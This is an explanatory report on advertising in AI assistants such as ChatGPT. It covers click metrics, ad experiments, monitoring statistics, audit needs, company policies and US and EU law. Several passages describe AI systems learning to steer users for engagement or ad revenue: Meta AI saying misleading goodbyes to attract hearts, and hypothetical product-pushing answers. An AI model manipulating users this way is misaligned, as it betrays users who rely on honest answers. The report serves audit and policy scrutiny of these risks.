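With six ads instead of one, revenue per user rose by 43%, installations from all results fell by 5%, and the share of users who searched on a given day fell by 2.2%. Searches per user rose by 3.3%. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan think this is because people couldn't find the app they wanted near the top and had to search again. A team with searches per user as its engagement target would have counted this increase as a success, even if it came from frustration.

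The losses are small compared with the gain in revenue, but the experiment may not have captured all of them. In the groups with four or more ads, the share of people searching kept falling further behind during the experiment. The store also has over 70% of its market, so its users had few alternatives. An assistant with strong competitors might lose people faster.

The results for advertisers depended on the search. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan took the 10,000 queries that produced the most ad installations and divided them into thirds by how often people installed the advertised app. In the top third, showing six ads raised revenue by about 52%. In the bottom third of queries, which made up 47% of all searches, extra ads did not raise revenue, and showing three ads reduced it by about 18%. The likely reason is that poor extra ads drew attention away from the first one, so its advertiser gained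 fewer customers. Revenue and installations were higher when a well-known app advertised on searches for its own name. The paper doesn't report advertisers' profits, so it can't show whether they were better off overall.

The store now uses a system that chooses the number of ads for each query based on recent revenue and installations. In a 22-day test, it earned about as much as always showing five ads, with about 3% more installations. The store keeps 10% of users in groups that each see a fixed number of ads. Similar groups would help monitor an assistant. If CTR dropped in all of them at once, the cause might be a holiday. A drop only in the groups with many ads would suggest that the ads were the cause.

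### Clicks that rise alone

A company also needs to know why CTR has gone up. Better matching and more deceptive wording both raise it, whereas a complete answer lowers it.

*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's msn.com in which a button that used to open Outlook.com was changed to open the Mail app. The new button drew extra clicks at first, but this increase shrank rapidly each day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before, and perhaps tried the one beside it to check that it still worked. They stopped the test early to avoid annoying users. A short test judged by clicks might have favoured the new button.

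This kind of confusion fades as people learn, so a rise in CTR that disappears within days is suspicious. A lasting rise can also come from confusion, because an advertiser can keep replacing one misleading ad with another. Staff can narrow down the cause by comparing CTR with a second measure.

| CTR | Second measure | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Satisfaction and purchases per click hold steady or rise | The ads match users' needs better |
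| Rises | Satisfaction or purchases per click fall | Wording misleads people, or they click by mistake |
| Rises | Fewer users return | Annoyed users have left, and those who remain click more |
| Falls | Satisfaction with answers rises | Answers have become more complete |
| Falls | Satisfaction with ads falls | Ads have got worse, and users may be learning to ignore them |
| Falls | Users close fewer ads | Users have stopped noticing ads |
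| Holds steady | Satisfaction falls | The cause lies outside the ads, or clicks don't reflect it |

The combinations suggest where to look, but each can have another cause. For example, SE Ranking's ChatGPT campaign drew many clicks but few sign-ups, which fits the row about misleading wording. Yet Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026), the firm's own account, doesn't indicate that the ads misled anyone.

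Purchases per click are a convenient second measure because they are simple to calculate. If CTR rises by half while purchases per impression stay the same, purchases per click fall by a third. Mistaken clicks, including failed attempts to close a banner, need a different check. One measure in *Predicting Audio Advertisement Quality* (2018) leaves out short visits and counts people instead of clicks, so one person's repeated taps don't set off an alarm.

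The average can also change because different people are seeing the ads. Lapis' *What Is a Good Conversion Rate for ChatGPT Ads in 2026?*, an advertising vendor's blog post, cites CTRs of 0.73% in the United States and 1.91% in Brazil. If an assistant that had shown ads only in the United States moved a fifth of its impressions to Brazil, its overall CTR would rise to 0.97%, even if nobody became more likely to click. The increase could hide a 10% fall in the US rate, so the company has to monitor each country separately.

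Advertisers can do only part of this work. OpenAI gives them figures for clicks, CTR and conversions but not for satisfaction, and Deda notes that they can't see the conversations in which their ads appeared. An advertiser could notice that clicks had stopped leading to sales but couldn't find out what those users had asked. OpenAI can compare clicks, sales and conversations.

To detect steering, a company could run the assistant on the same requests with and without its instructions about sponsors, and compare how often it recommends the sponsored product. The book experiment showed that satisfaction is the wrong measure to add to click rate for this purpose.

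### Clicks from people in difficulty

Suppose a loan ad has a CTR of 0.7% in ordinary conversations about money and 3% in conversations about overdue rent. The difference may be harmless, because people who need money are more interested in loans, or these users may be desperate enough to believe a bad offer. A reviewer could test two headlines among them, one that says "No credit checks" and one that states the fee. If far fewer people click when they can see the fee, the high CTR depended on their not knowing it.

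A system optimized for clicks would respond to the same 3% by showing the ad more often. Horwitz and Tham reported for Reuters that, according to internal Meta documents, users who click on a scam ad tend to see more of them, because Meta's system treats the click as a sign of interest. The ranking formula for search ads shows how this can happen. If one click raises a user's predicted CTR for similar ads from 1% to 2%, the next scammer can win the same space with half the bid.

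The prediction may well be correct. In the location-tracking study, people who had clicked on ads more often in the past were more likely to click on the next one. A more accurate model would therefore be better at finding people who fall for scams. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by keeping ads away from sensitive conversations and from accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. But Deda found ads on 28.69% of commercial healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. These figures measure only how often ads appeared, and a commercial healthcare prompt may not be sensitive if, for example, it is about vitamins. About 95% of the healthcare ads matched the topic, but that is less reassuring when a frightened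 user sees an ad for a cure.

Exclusion also makes CTR less useful as a warning. No ad appears in conversations that the filter recognises as sensitive, so there are no clicks to count. When the filter misses one, the company records it as an ordinary conversation and includes any click in the ordinary average. Similarly, a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult is counted as an adult. The company can find such cases only by checking independently, for instance by having a different classifier or a human reviewer examine a random sample of conversations in which someone clicked on an ad. Human review would intrude on users' privacy.

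### How many impressions a warning needs

Clicks on ads are rare, so small changes in CTR are hard to distinguish from luck. A standard approximation for the number of impressions needed in each of two groups is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the usual CTR and d is the change that the company wants to detect. The 16 is a rounded figure that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. At the 0.68% that Search Engine Roundtable reported for ChatGPT, a relative fall of 5% means a drop of 0.034 percentage points, so

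n = 16 × 0.0068 × 0.9932 ÷ 0.00034² ≈ 935,000

Because the formula squares d, a change half as large takes four times as many impressions.

| Relative fall in CTR | Impressions per group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 935,000 |
| 10% | 234,000 |
| 20% | 58,000 |

These figures assume that impressions are independent, which isn't quite true when the same people see many ads and some of them click habitually. If each user saw 20 ads and clicks by the same user had a correlation of 0.01, the company would need 19% more impressions, or about 1.1 million per group to detect the 5% fall.

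ChatGPT as a whole has more than enough traffic. OpenAI reported annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion in August, or about $2.7 million a day. At the original price of $60 per thousand impressions, that would mean about 45 million impressions a day, and more if the average price were lower. A group that accounted for one impression in 1,000 would have 45,000 a day and reach 935,000 in three weeks, while a group that accounted for one in 100,000 would take more than five years. An assistant with a thousandth of ChatGPT's traffic would need three weeks to collect enough impressions from all its users.

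Large changes are much easier to detect. About 3,500 impressions per group are enough to notice that a CTR has doubled from 0.68%, and the group with one impression in 100,000 would collect that many in about eight days. A company could therefore catch a sudden surge of clicks on loan ads among a small group of tenants but miss a slow increase. It would catch the surge only if it had already defined those tenants as a group to monitor.

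Watching many groups also produces false alarms. With 200 groups, each tested weekly at the 5% level, staff would get about ten a week and might soon stop reading them. Setting the false-alarm rate at one in 1,000 would cut this to about one every five weeks, but detecting a 5% fall would then take about 2 million impressions per group, roughly twice as many as before. For very small groups, reading a sample of conversations is probably a better use of time than waiting for a statistically significant result.

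### When the warning costs money

Google had a commercial reason to act on ad blindness, since people who ignore ads don't generate revenue. That helps explain why it was willing to halve the number of ads on phones. But when misleading ads or desperate users push CTR up, the company has a commercial reason to leave the cause alone, because under click billing the extra clicks bring in more revenue.

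According to PPC Land, Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems rate fraud as at least 95% likely. If an advertiser falls below that threshold but still looks suspicious, Meta responds to the warning by charging it more, as a deterrent. The higher price reduces the number of scam ads that Meta sells, but Meta also earns more from each one that still wins an auction, which makes up for some of the lost income. Some suspected advertisers will be honest, which is a reason not to ban them on weak evidence. But the users who see the remaining ads get no benefit from the higher price.

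Goodhart's law applies to warnings too. Suppose managers promise a team a bonus if the CTR on loan ads among tenants behind on their rent stays below 2%. The ads now get 30 clicks from 1,000 impressions, or 3%. The team could make the ads more honest, or it could show them another 1,000 times to tenants in this group who hardly ever click. If those impressions bring 2 more clicks, the CTR falls to 1.6% and the team gets its bonus, although total clicks have risen from 30 to 32.

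The team could get the same result without changing the ads, by narrowing the definition of "behind on their rent" or by averaging over a month instead of a week. Either decision might look reasonable to an outsider, which is why OpenAI's unpublished trust measures are hard to assess. The company cites them in support of expanding its advertising, so its staff have a reason to want good results, but that isn't evidence that anyone has manipulated the figures.

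A company can make such manipulation harder by fixing the definitions and thresholds before a launch and sending the alarms to people whose pay doesn't depend on advertising. It can also test whether the alarm still works by having someone outside the advertising team add a burst of artificial clicks on loan ads to a copy of the log and see whether anyone asks about it.

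## Promises, limits and laws that keep clicks from shaping answers

An alarm goes off only after some users have seen the ads that triggered it. A company can also state in advance what it won't do for advertising money. OpenAI did this in January 2026, before it showed its first ads.

### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) commits the company to five principles:

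- **Mission alignment:** advertising supports OpenAI's mission and makes AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence:** ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. Ads are separate from answers and clearly labelled.
- **Conversation privacy:** advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- **Choice and control:** users can turn off personalisation and clear their ad data, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
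- **Long-term value:** OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience above revenue.

The only metric the principles rule out is time spent. They don't mention clicks, return visits or the number of daily ChatGPT users. A team could therefore follow their wording while rewarding suggested questions that get clicks, even though each click makes the conversation longer.

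OpenAI couldn't promise to ignore clicks altogether, because it charges advertisers for them. It also chooses ads partly by how a user has interacted with earlier ones, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the announcement that accompanied its first ads. But it could, for example, promise not to use clicks on ads, product links or suggested questions to train or select the models that write answers.

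The promise of answer independence is also open to interpretation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company "will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". This rules out a bootmaker paying for a mention. It doesn't clearly rule out OpenAI choosing a version of ChatGPT because it brings in more ad revenue, since no advertiser would have paid for any particular answer. The written principle goes further, because a version chosen for revenue would not be optimised for what is most helpful. However, OpenAI decides what counts as helpful and doesn't publish how it measures this.

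It is also unclear whether a suggested question counts as an answer. Replies from a Sponsored Agent, which a business pays for, presumably don't count as answers.

### How ad income could still influence answers

OpenAI keeps the software that selects ads apart from the software that writes replies. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries to find ads that might match. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. If the ad system is slow or fails, the reply appears anyway. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that the system interprets what the user wants over several turns and then runs an auction.

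Information about the conversation is therefore sent to the ad system, and as long as nothing comes back, a bid can't change the answer. But ad income could influence answers through decisions that people at the company make. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does any of the following, but its technical separation of ads from answers would not prevent it.

One such decision is which model to release. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT that users find equally helpful, but one mentions products slightly more often, so ads suit 26.8% of its conversations instead of 26%. A manager who saw the figure would have a reason to prefer that version, since it offers 3% more advertising space with no visible drawback. If the same thing happened with ten releases in a row, ads would suit about 35% of conversations, even though nobody had told the model to promote anything and each choice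 had looked harmless.

Suggested questions could have a similar effect. After an answer about blisters, an assistant might offer "How do I treat one?" or "Which boots prevent them?" The second question leads to a conversation where a boot ad fits. Since about two-thirds of ChatGPT's ads appear after the second prompt or later, any change that lengthens conversations creates more room for ads.

Assistants could also mention products more readily in their answers. The Center for Humane Technology (2025), a campaign group, imagines a job-seeker who asks how to impress in an interview and gets advice about clothes, because fashion retailers bring in more ad revenue than career counsellors. It argues that a model rewarded for ad revenue could learn such habits without any engineer designing them. This is plausible given that Meta AI learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, because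 goodbyes attracted hearts. But OpenAI would have to include ad revenue, or something closely related to it, in the reward.

Finally, OpenAI decides which conversations are too sensitive for ads. In January, it ruled out ads near topics "like health, mental health or politics". The November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) gives narrower examples, such as a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. It also lets approved American advertisers promote products and services including dental care, health insurance and hospitals. The change may be sensible, since a question about toothbrushes isn't sensitive. But it also opens more conversations to advertising, and OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of the change because it earns money from it.

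### What an outside auditor would need to see

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, propose three tests that an audit could use. An auditor should be able to tell that a commercial influence exists and where it enters, estimate how much it changes the output, and give users a way to discount or reverse it. They define the size of the influence as

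P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the conversation. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends the product with the commercial intervention π in place, and the second is the probability without it. If an assistant recommends a sponsor's boots in 24% of answers with the intervention and 22% without, the influence is 2 percentage points.

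By the formula in the previous section, an auditor would need about 6,900 answers from each version to detect a difference that small. A computer can generate them without involving any users, so in that respect influence on answers is easier to measure than a change in CTR.

The second probability is the hard part. An auditor can delete an instruction from the system prompt, but if the influence comes from training, there may be no uninfluenced version to compare with. Comparing ChatGPT's free and ad-free plans wouldn't solve this, because a model with a learned habit of mentioning products would show the same habit on both plans. An auditor would therefore need to see:

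- the standing instructions for the models that write answers and suggested questions
- the data and rewards that engineers used to train them, including any record of clicks
- the measures that managers saw when they chose which version to release, and their reasons for choosing it
- earlier versions of the models, or versions trained without the suspect signal, to run on the same requests.

Most of this is available only to the company. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that users can't check answers for commercial bias without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process.

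*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilots with the measurement firms DoubleVerify and IAS to evaluate "brand suitability", meaning whether ads appear in conversations that advertisers would be comfortable with. These evaluations protect users insofar as advertisers want to avoid distressing conversations, but they wouldn't show whether ChatGPT's answers had become more commercial.

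### Free access and who pays for it

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't afford to pay. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* lists the cheapest ad-free plan, Plus, at $20 a month and Go, which has ads, at $8. For many people, even $8 is too much for a service that can tutor them or explain a letter from their landlord. The Spanish learner who never clicks on anything also benefits, because other people's clicks help pay for the lessons.

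This is a strong argument for some advertising, although by the estimates quoted earlier, ads so far pay for only about a fifth of the computing that free users need.

The argument gives less support to choosing ads by their clicks. OpenAI could in principle fund the same free service by selling impressions and rejecting ads that disappoint people, though advertisers might not pay enough. The Next Web reports that the price of a thousand impressions fell from $60 to as little as $25 within ten weeks of launch, which helped push OpenAI towards selling clicks.

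### What a limit on ads would do

*Monetizing Intelligence* examines this trade-off in a mathematical model of an assistant company with no competitors. Users differ in how much they value a better assistant, which the model represents as a number θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each type of user, the company chooses the quality of the service q, the intensity of the ads α (from 0 to 1) and a subscription price T. The user's net benefit is

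θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

where δ is the share of the quality that ads destroy at full intensity. They might destroy it by biasing answers, or by making users trust the assistant less and tell it less. Providing quality costs the company q² ÷ 2, and its income from ads is

mqα + r(α − α² ÷ 2)

The first part, weighted by m, grows with quality because a better assistant understands what people want and can match ads to it. The second part, weighted by r, doesn't depend on quality.

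Without ads, the company gives nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. It could sell them a cheap plan, but some of its best customers would switch to it. Ads make it worth serving some of these users, because improving their service also raises ad revenue.

Advertising leaves other users worse off. In one of the paper's examples, where δ is 0.6, m is 0.2 and r is 0.15, the formulas imply that 42% of users are better off with advertising, 33% are worse off and 25% get nothing useful either way. Those worse off include the 15% who see no ads. Their service is unchanged, but they pay more for it because the plans just below theirs have become less attractive.

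If a regulator limits the intensity of ads, they do less damage to the service, but the company also earns less from each improvement in quality, so it provides lower quality to the users whose service the ads fund. In another of the paper's examples, where δ is 0.9, m is 0.5 and r is 0.18, a moderate limit is better for users in total than either extreme.

| Limit on ad intensity | Total net benefit to users |
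|---|---|
| None | 0.0316 |
| 78% of full intensity | 0.0490 |
| Complete ban | 0.0417 |

This example is harsh, since ads at full intensity cut the assistant's quality by nine-tenths. In the milder example, where a quarter of users get nothing useful, limiting ads to slightly below full intensity instead makes users worse off in total, because some lose a service that ads had only just made worthwhile. The best policy therefore depends on how much damage ads do and how much they reward quality, and the paper doesn't estimate either for a real assistant.

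In the model, users' benefit depends only on the service and its price, so it also leaves out what happens after a click, such as the fees on a bad loan that a borrower found through an ad. A limit on the quantity of ads would still let a company fill the allowed space with the ads people click on most.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic decided not to put ads in its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers and product placements that users didn't ask for. It gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while an assistant funded by ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

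Anthropic objects even to ads that stay outside the answer, because they would reward it for increasing how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short. OpenAI has renounced time spent as a goal, but not how often people return. Anthropic also argues that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set for a model shape its behaviour, so advertising incentives could have unpredictable results.

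Having no ads removes one commercial incentive but not all of them. A company funded by subscriptions wants people to renew, and it could still train suggested questions on clicks. Anthropic also gained from its position. According to The Next Web, its daily active users rose by 11% after it ran Super Bowl commercials attacking ads in AI. The company can also change its no-ads policy, just as OpenAI can change its principles. Anthropic acknowledges that the choice has trade-offs and says it will be open about its reasons if it ever has to revisit it.

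Going without ads mainly hurts people who can't pay, because subscribers and business customers then have to fund any free service. Altman made this point in reply to the commercials, saying that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" while OpenAI needs to reach billions who can't afford subscriptions. Anthropic does offer a free version of Claude, but to far fewer people.

Perplexity, an AI search company, tested sponsored follow-up questions, which let advertisers pay to influence what the user asks next. It later gave up advertising, saying it was concerned about users' trust.

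### A resignation over incentives

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day ChatGPT's ads began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. People have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, she writes, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She warns that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect. She doesn't think ads are unethical, though, and accepts that they can help keep AI available to people who can't pay.

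She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building a business that gave it strong incentives to override its own rules. She cites Facebook as a precedent. It once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes, then gradually gave up those commitments as its advertising grew. She also cites reports that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users. If those reports are right, the gap in the wording of the long-term-value principle matters in practice.

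Hitzig proposes three alternatives. Companies that use AI to replace expensive labour could pay a surcharge that funds free access, as American telecom companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. An independent board that includes user representatives could make binding decisions about which conversational data a company may use for ads. A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does for its members' health records.

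The surcharge would most directly remove the need for ads, but a company that imposed it alone could lose business customers to rivals. The telecom fund works because every carrier has to contribute. A board would be easier for one company to set up, but it would need the auditor's access described above to do more than approve written policies.

OpenAI's public defence addresses only part of this. Altman aimed his argument about access at Anthropic, and it has less force against Hitzig, who also wants free access. OpenAI also cites its principles and reports that ads have had no effect on its measures of trust. But Hitzig worries about what will happen to those principles when they become expensive to keep.

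In ten months of advertising, OpenAI has added ads during image generation, Sponsored Agents and some health advertisers. In its August revenue announcement, it also said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. This is the kind of expansion that Hitzig and Anthropic expected. But OpenAI still labels its ads, keeps them separate from answers and promises that answers are independent of them, and nobody has shown that it has broken that promise.

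### Comparing the safeguards

Companies don't have to rely on promises alone, because they can build some protections into their products. The table compares seven of them.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems for ads and answers | A bid or an ad changing the text of an answer | Costs little, but misses influence through training and release decisions |
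| Satisfaction as a minimum | Showing ads likely to disappoint, whatever the bid | Some revenue, and useful ads that the model underrates |
| Satisfaction as a weighted term | Small gains in revenue at a large cost to users | Some revenue, and a high enough bid can still win |
| Long-term holdout groups | Slow harm going unnoticed | Revenue from the group, and months of waiting |
| Surveys | Rewarding clicks that people regret at once | Answers are scarce, and people who don't notice steering won't report it |
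| Ad-free plans | Exposure to ads for people who pay | Misses people who can't pay |
| Excluding minors and sensitive topics | Ads reaching people when they are easiest to exploit | Some revenue and some useful ads, and misses whatever the filter misses |

The two bootmakers' ads show the difference between a minimum and a weighted term. Ad A had a predicted satisfaction of 0.95 and ad B 0.80. With a weight of $0.05 on satisfaction, A wins, but B can win the space back by raising its bid from $3 to just over $3.12. With a minimum of 0.85, B can't appear however high its bid. The minimum is better protection against a rich advertiser with a bad product, but it treats an ad that scores 0.86 the same as one that scores 0.99, so advertisers have no reason to improve once they pass. A company could combine the two, with a minimum for every ad and a weighted term to rank those that pass. The minimum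 and the weighted term depend on the same predictions, so both fail if the model predicts high satisfaction for an ad that is only appealing.

Surveys like those Cunningham and colleagues describe could improve those predictions if the company waited long enough before asking, because a borrower asked a minute after the click can't report what they will learn when the loan comes due.

Keeping 1% of its users free of ads for a year as a holdout group would cost OpenAI only about $10 million at August's rate of revenue. Comparing this group with other users would show whether ads made people use or trust ChatGPT less. It wouldn't show whether ad income had changed the answers, because both groups would talk to the same model. To test that, OpenAI would need a second group whose model had been trained and selected by people with no access to data about ads.

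Ad-free plans give people a real choice, as does ChatGPT's option to see no ads in exchange for fewer free messages. But *Monetizing Intelligence* shows why the company's interests may conflict with those of its subscribers, because it can charge more for ad-free plans when the plans with ads are worse.

Keeping ads out of a conversation is the most direct way to protect people in difficulty. OpenAI's policies bar ads from conversations about housing instability or serious financial hardship, so no lender should appear below an answer about overdue rent. This also excludes ads for free advice, so the answer itself has to mention that help. The same policies allow approved American advertisers to promote personal loans in other conversations, such as one about paying for a new kitchen.

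How well this works depends on the filter. Suppose one conversation in 50 is sensitive and the filter catches 95% of those. One conversation in 1,000 would be both sensitive and open to ads, which is a million a week for a service with a billion conversations a week. A stricter filter would catch more of them, but it would also block ads in more conversations that aren't sensitive, and the company would lose revenue.

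### US law

In March 2026, US Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). It would ban companies from advertising to a chatbot user who they know, or should have realised from the circumstances, is under 18. It would also ban a chatbot's recommendation to a minor if a financial connection with the seller materially affects how strongly the chatbot makes it. The second ban would cover an assistant instructed to praise a sponsor's boots, but probably not one that had learned to promote whatever people click on, regardless of who sells it.

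Two other provisions of the bill could apply to click optimisation, though the bill doesn't mention clicks. One would ban a company from using a known minor's personal data to train an algorithm, except to find and fix risks. The bill defines personal data broadly enough to include a record of clicks linked to an account, and an algorithm broadly enough to include a model that predicts clicks. The other provision would ban features that encourage compulsive use, including notifications and "any form of solicitation of engagement". A court might decide that this includes suggested questions, though the bill doesn't name them.

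The Youth AI Privacy Act would let state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sue companies. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a statement from a privacy group that supports the bill, reports that the committee approved it on August 5 after removing individuals' right to sue. Committee approval doesn't make the bill law, and the bill would not protect adults if it passed. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* describes a separate proposal that relies more on parents.

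For adults, the main federal protection is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

Optimising for clicks doesn't in itself break either rule. But if ad income influenced ChatGPT's answers while OpenAI told users that it didn't, the FTC could argue under Section 5 that OpenAI had deceived them. The FTC would have a weaker case over clicks, because OpenAI makes no promise about them in its principles. It could also argue that ads which exploit people in financial distress are unfair, but it would have to show substantial harm.

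The Center for Humane Technology argues that existing disclosure rules don't fit AI systems that learn to steer people. A company can label a sentence that an advertiser paid for, but if a model has gradually learned to mention products more often, there is no particular sentence to label.

### EU law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A system that targeted desperate tenants with ruinous loans might break that rule. Most click optimisation would not, because the harm has to be significant and the Act's preamble accepts ordinary, lawful advertising. The Act also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so it is arguable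 whether the ban covers manipulation that a model learned from click rewards without anyone intending it.

EU consumer law requires sellers and search services to disclose when someone has paid for a higher place in search results. This rule does not cover a system that favours popular products because it was trained on clicks, since no one has paid for the ranking.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) may reveal more about how ChatGPT's ads work. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, to users' mental and physical well-being and to fundamental rights.

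Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in this assessment and publish a searchable archive of its ads. The archive has to show what each ad said, who paid for it, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached, but it doesn't have to show how many of them clicked. OpenAI will also face independent audits.

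None of these duties prohibits optimising for clicks. The DSA bans manipulative interface design only on online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The new duties also may not cover all of ChatGPT. OpenAI declared 159.1 million users for its search function, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still fall under the risk assessment as a "related system".

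The DSA's data-access rules may matter most for clicks. Researchers approved by the authorities can request a service's internal data to study the risks it creates. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites. Once these rules apply to ChatGPT, researchers could ask OpenAI for click rates by type of ad and conversation, and check whether its filters keep loan ads away from people who can't pay their rent.
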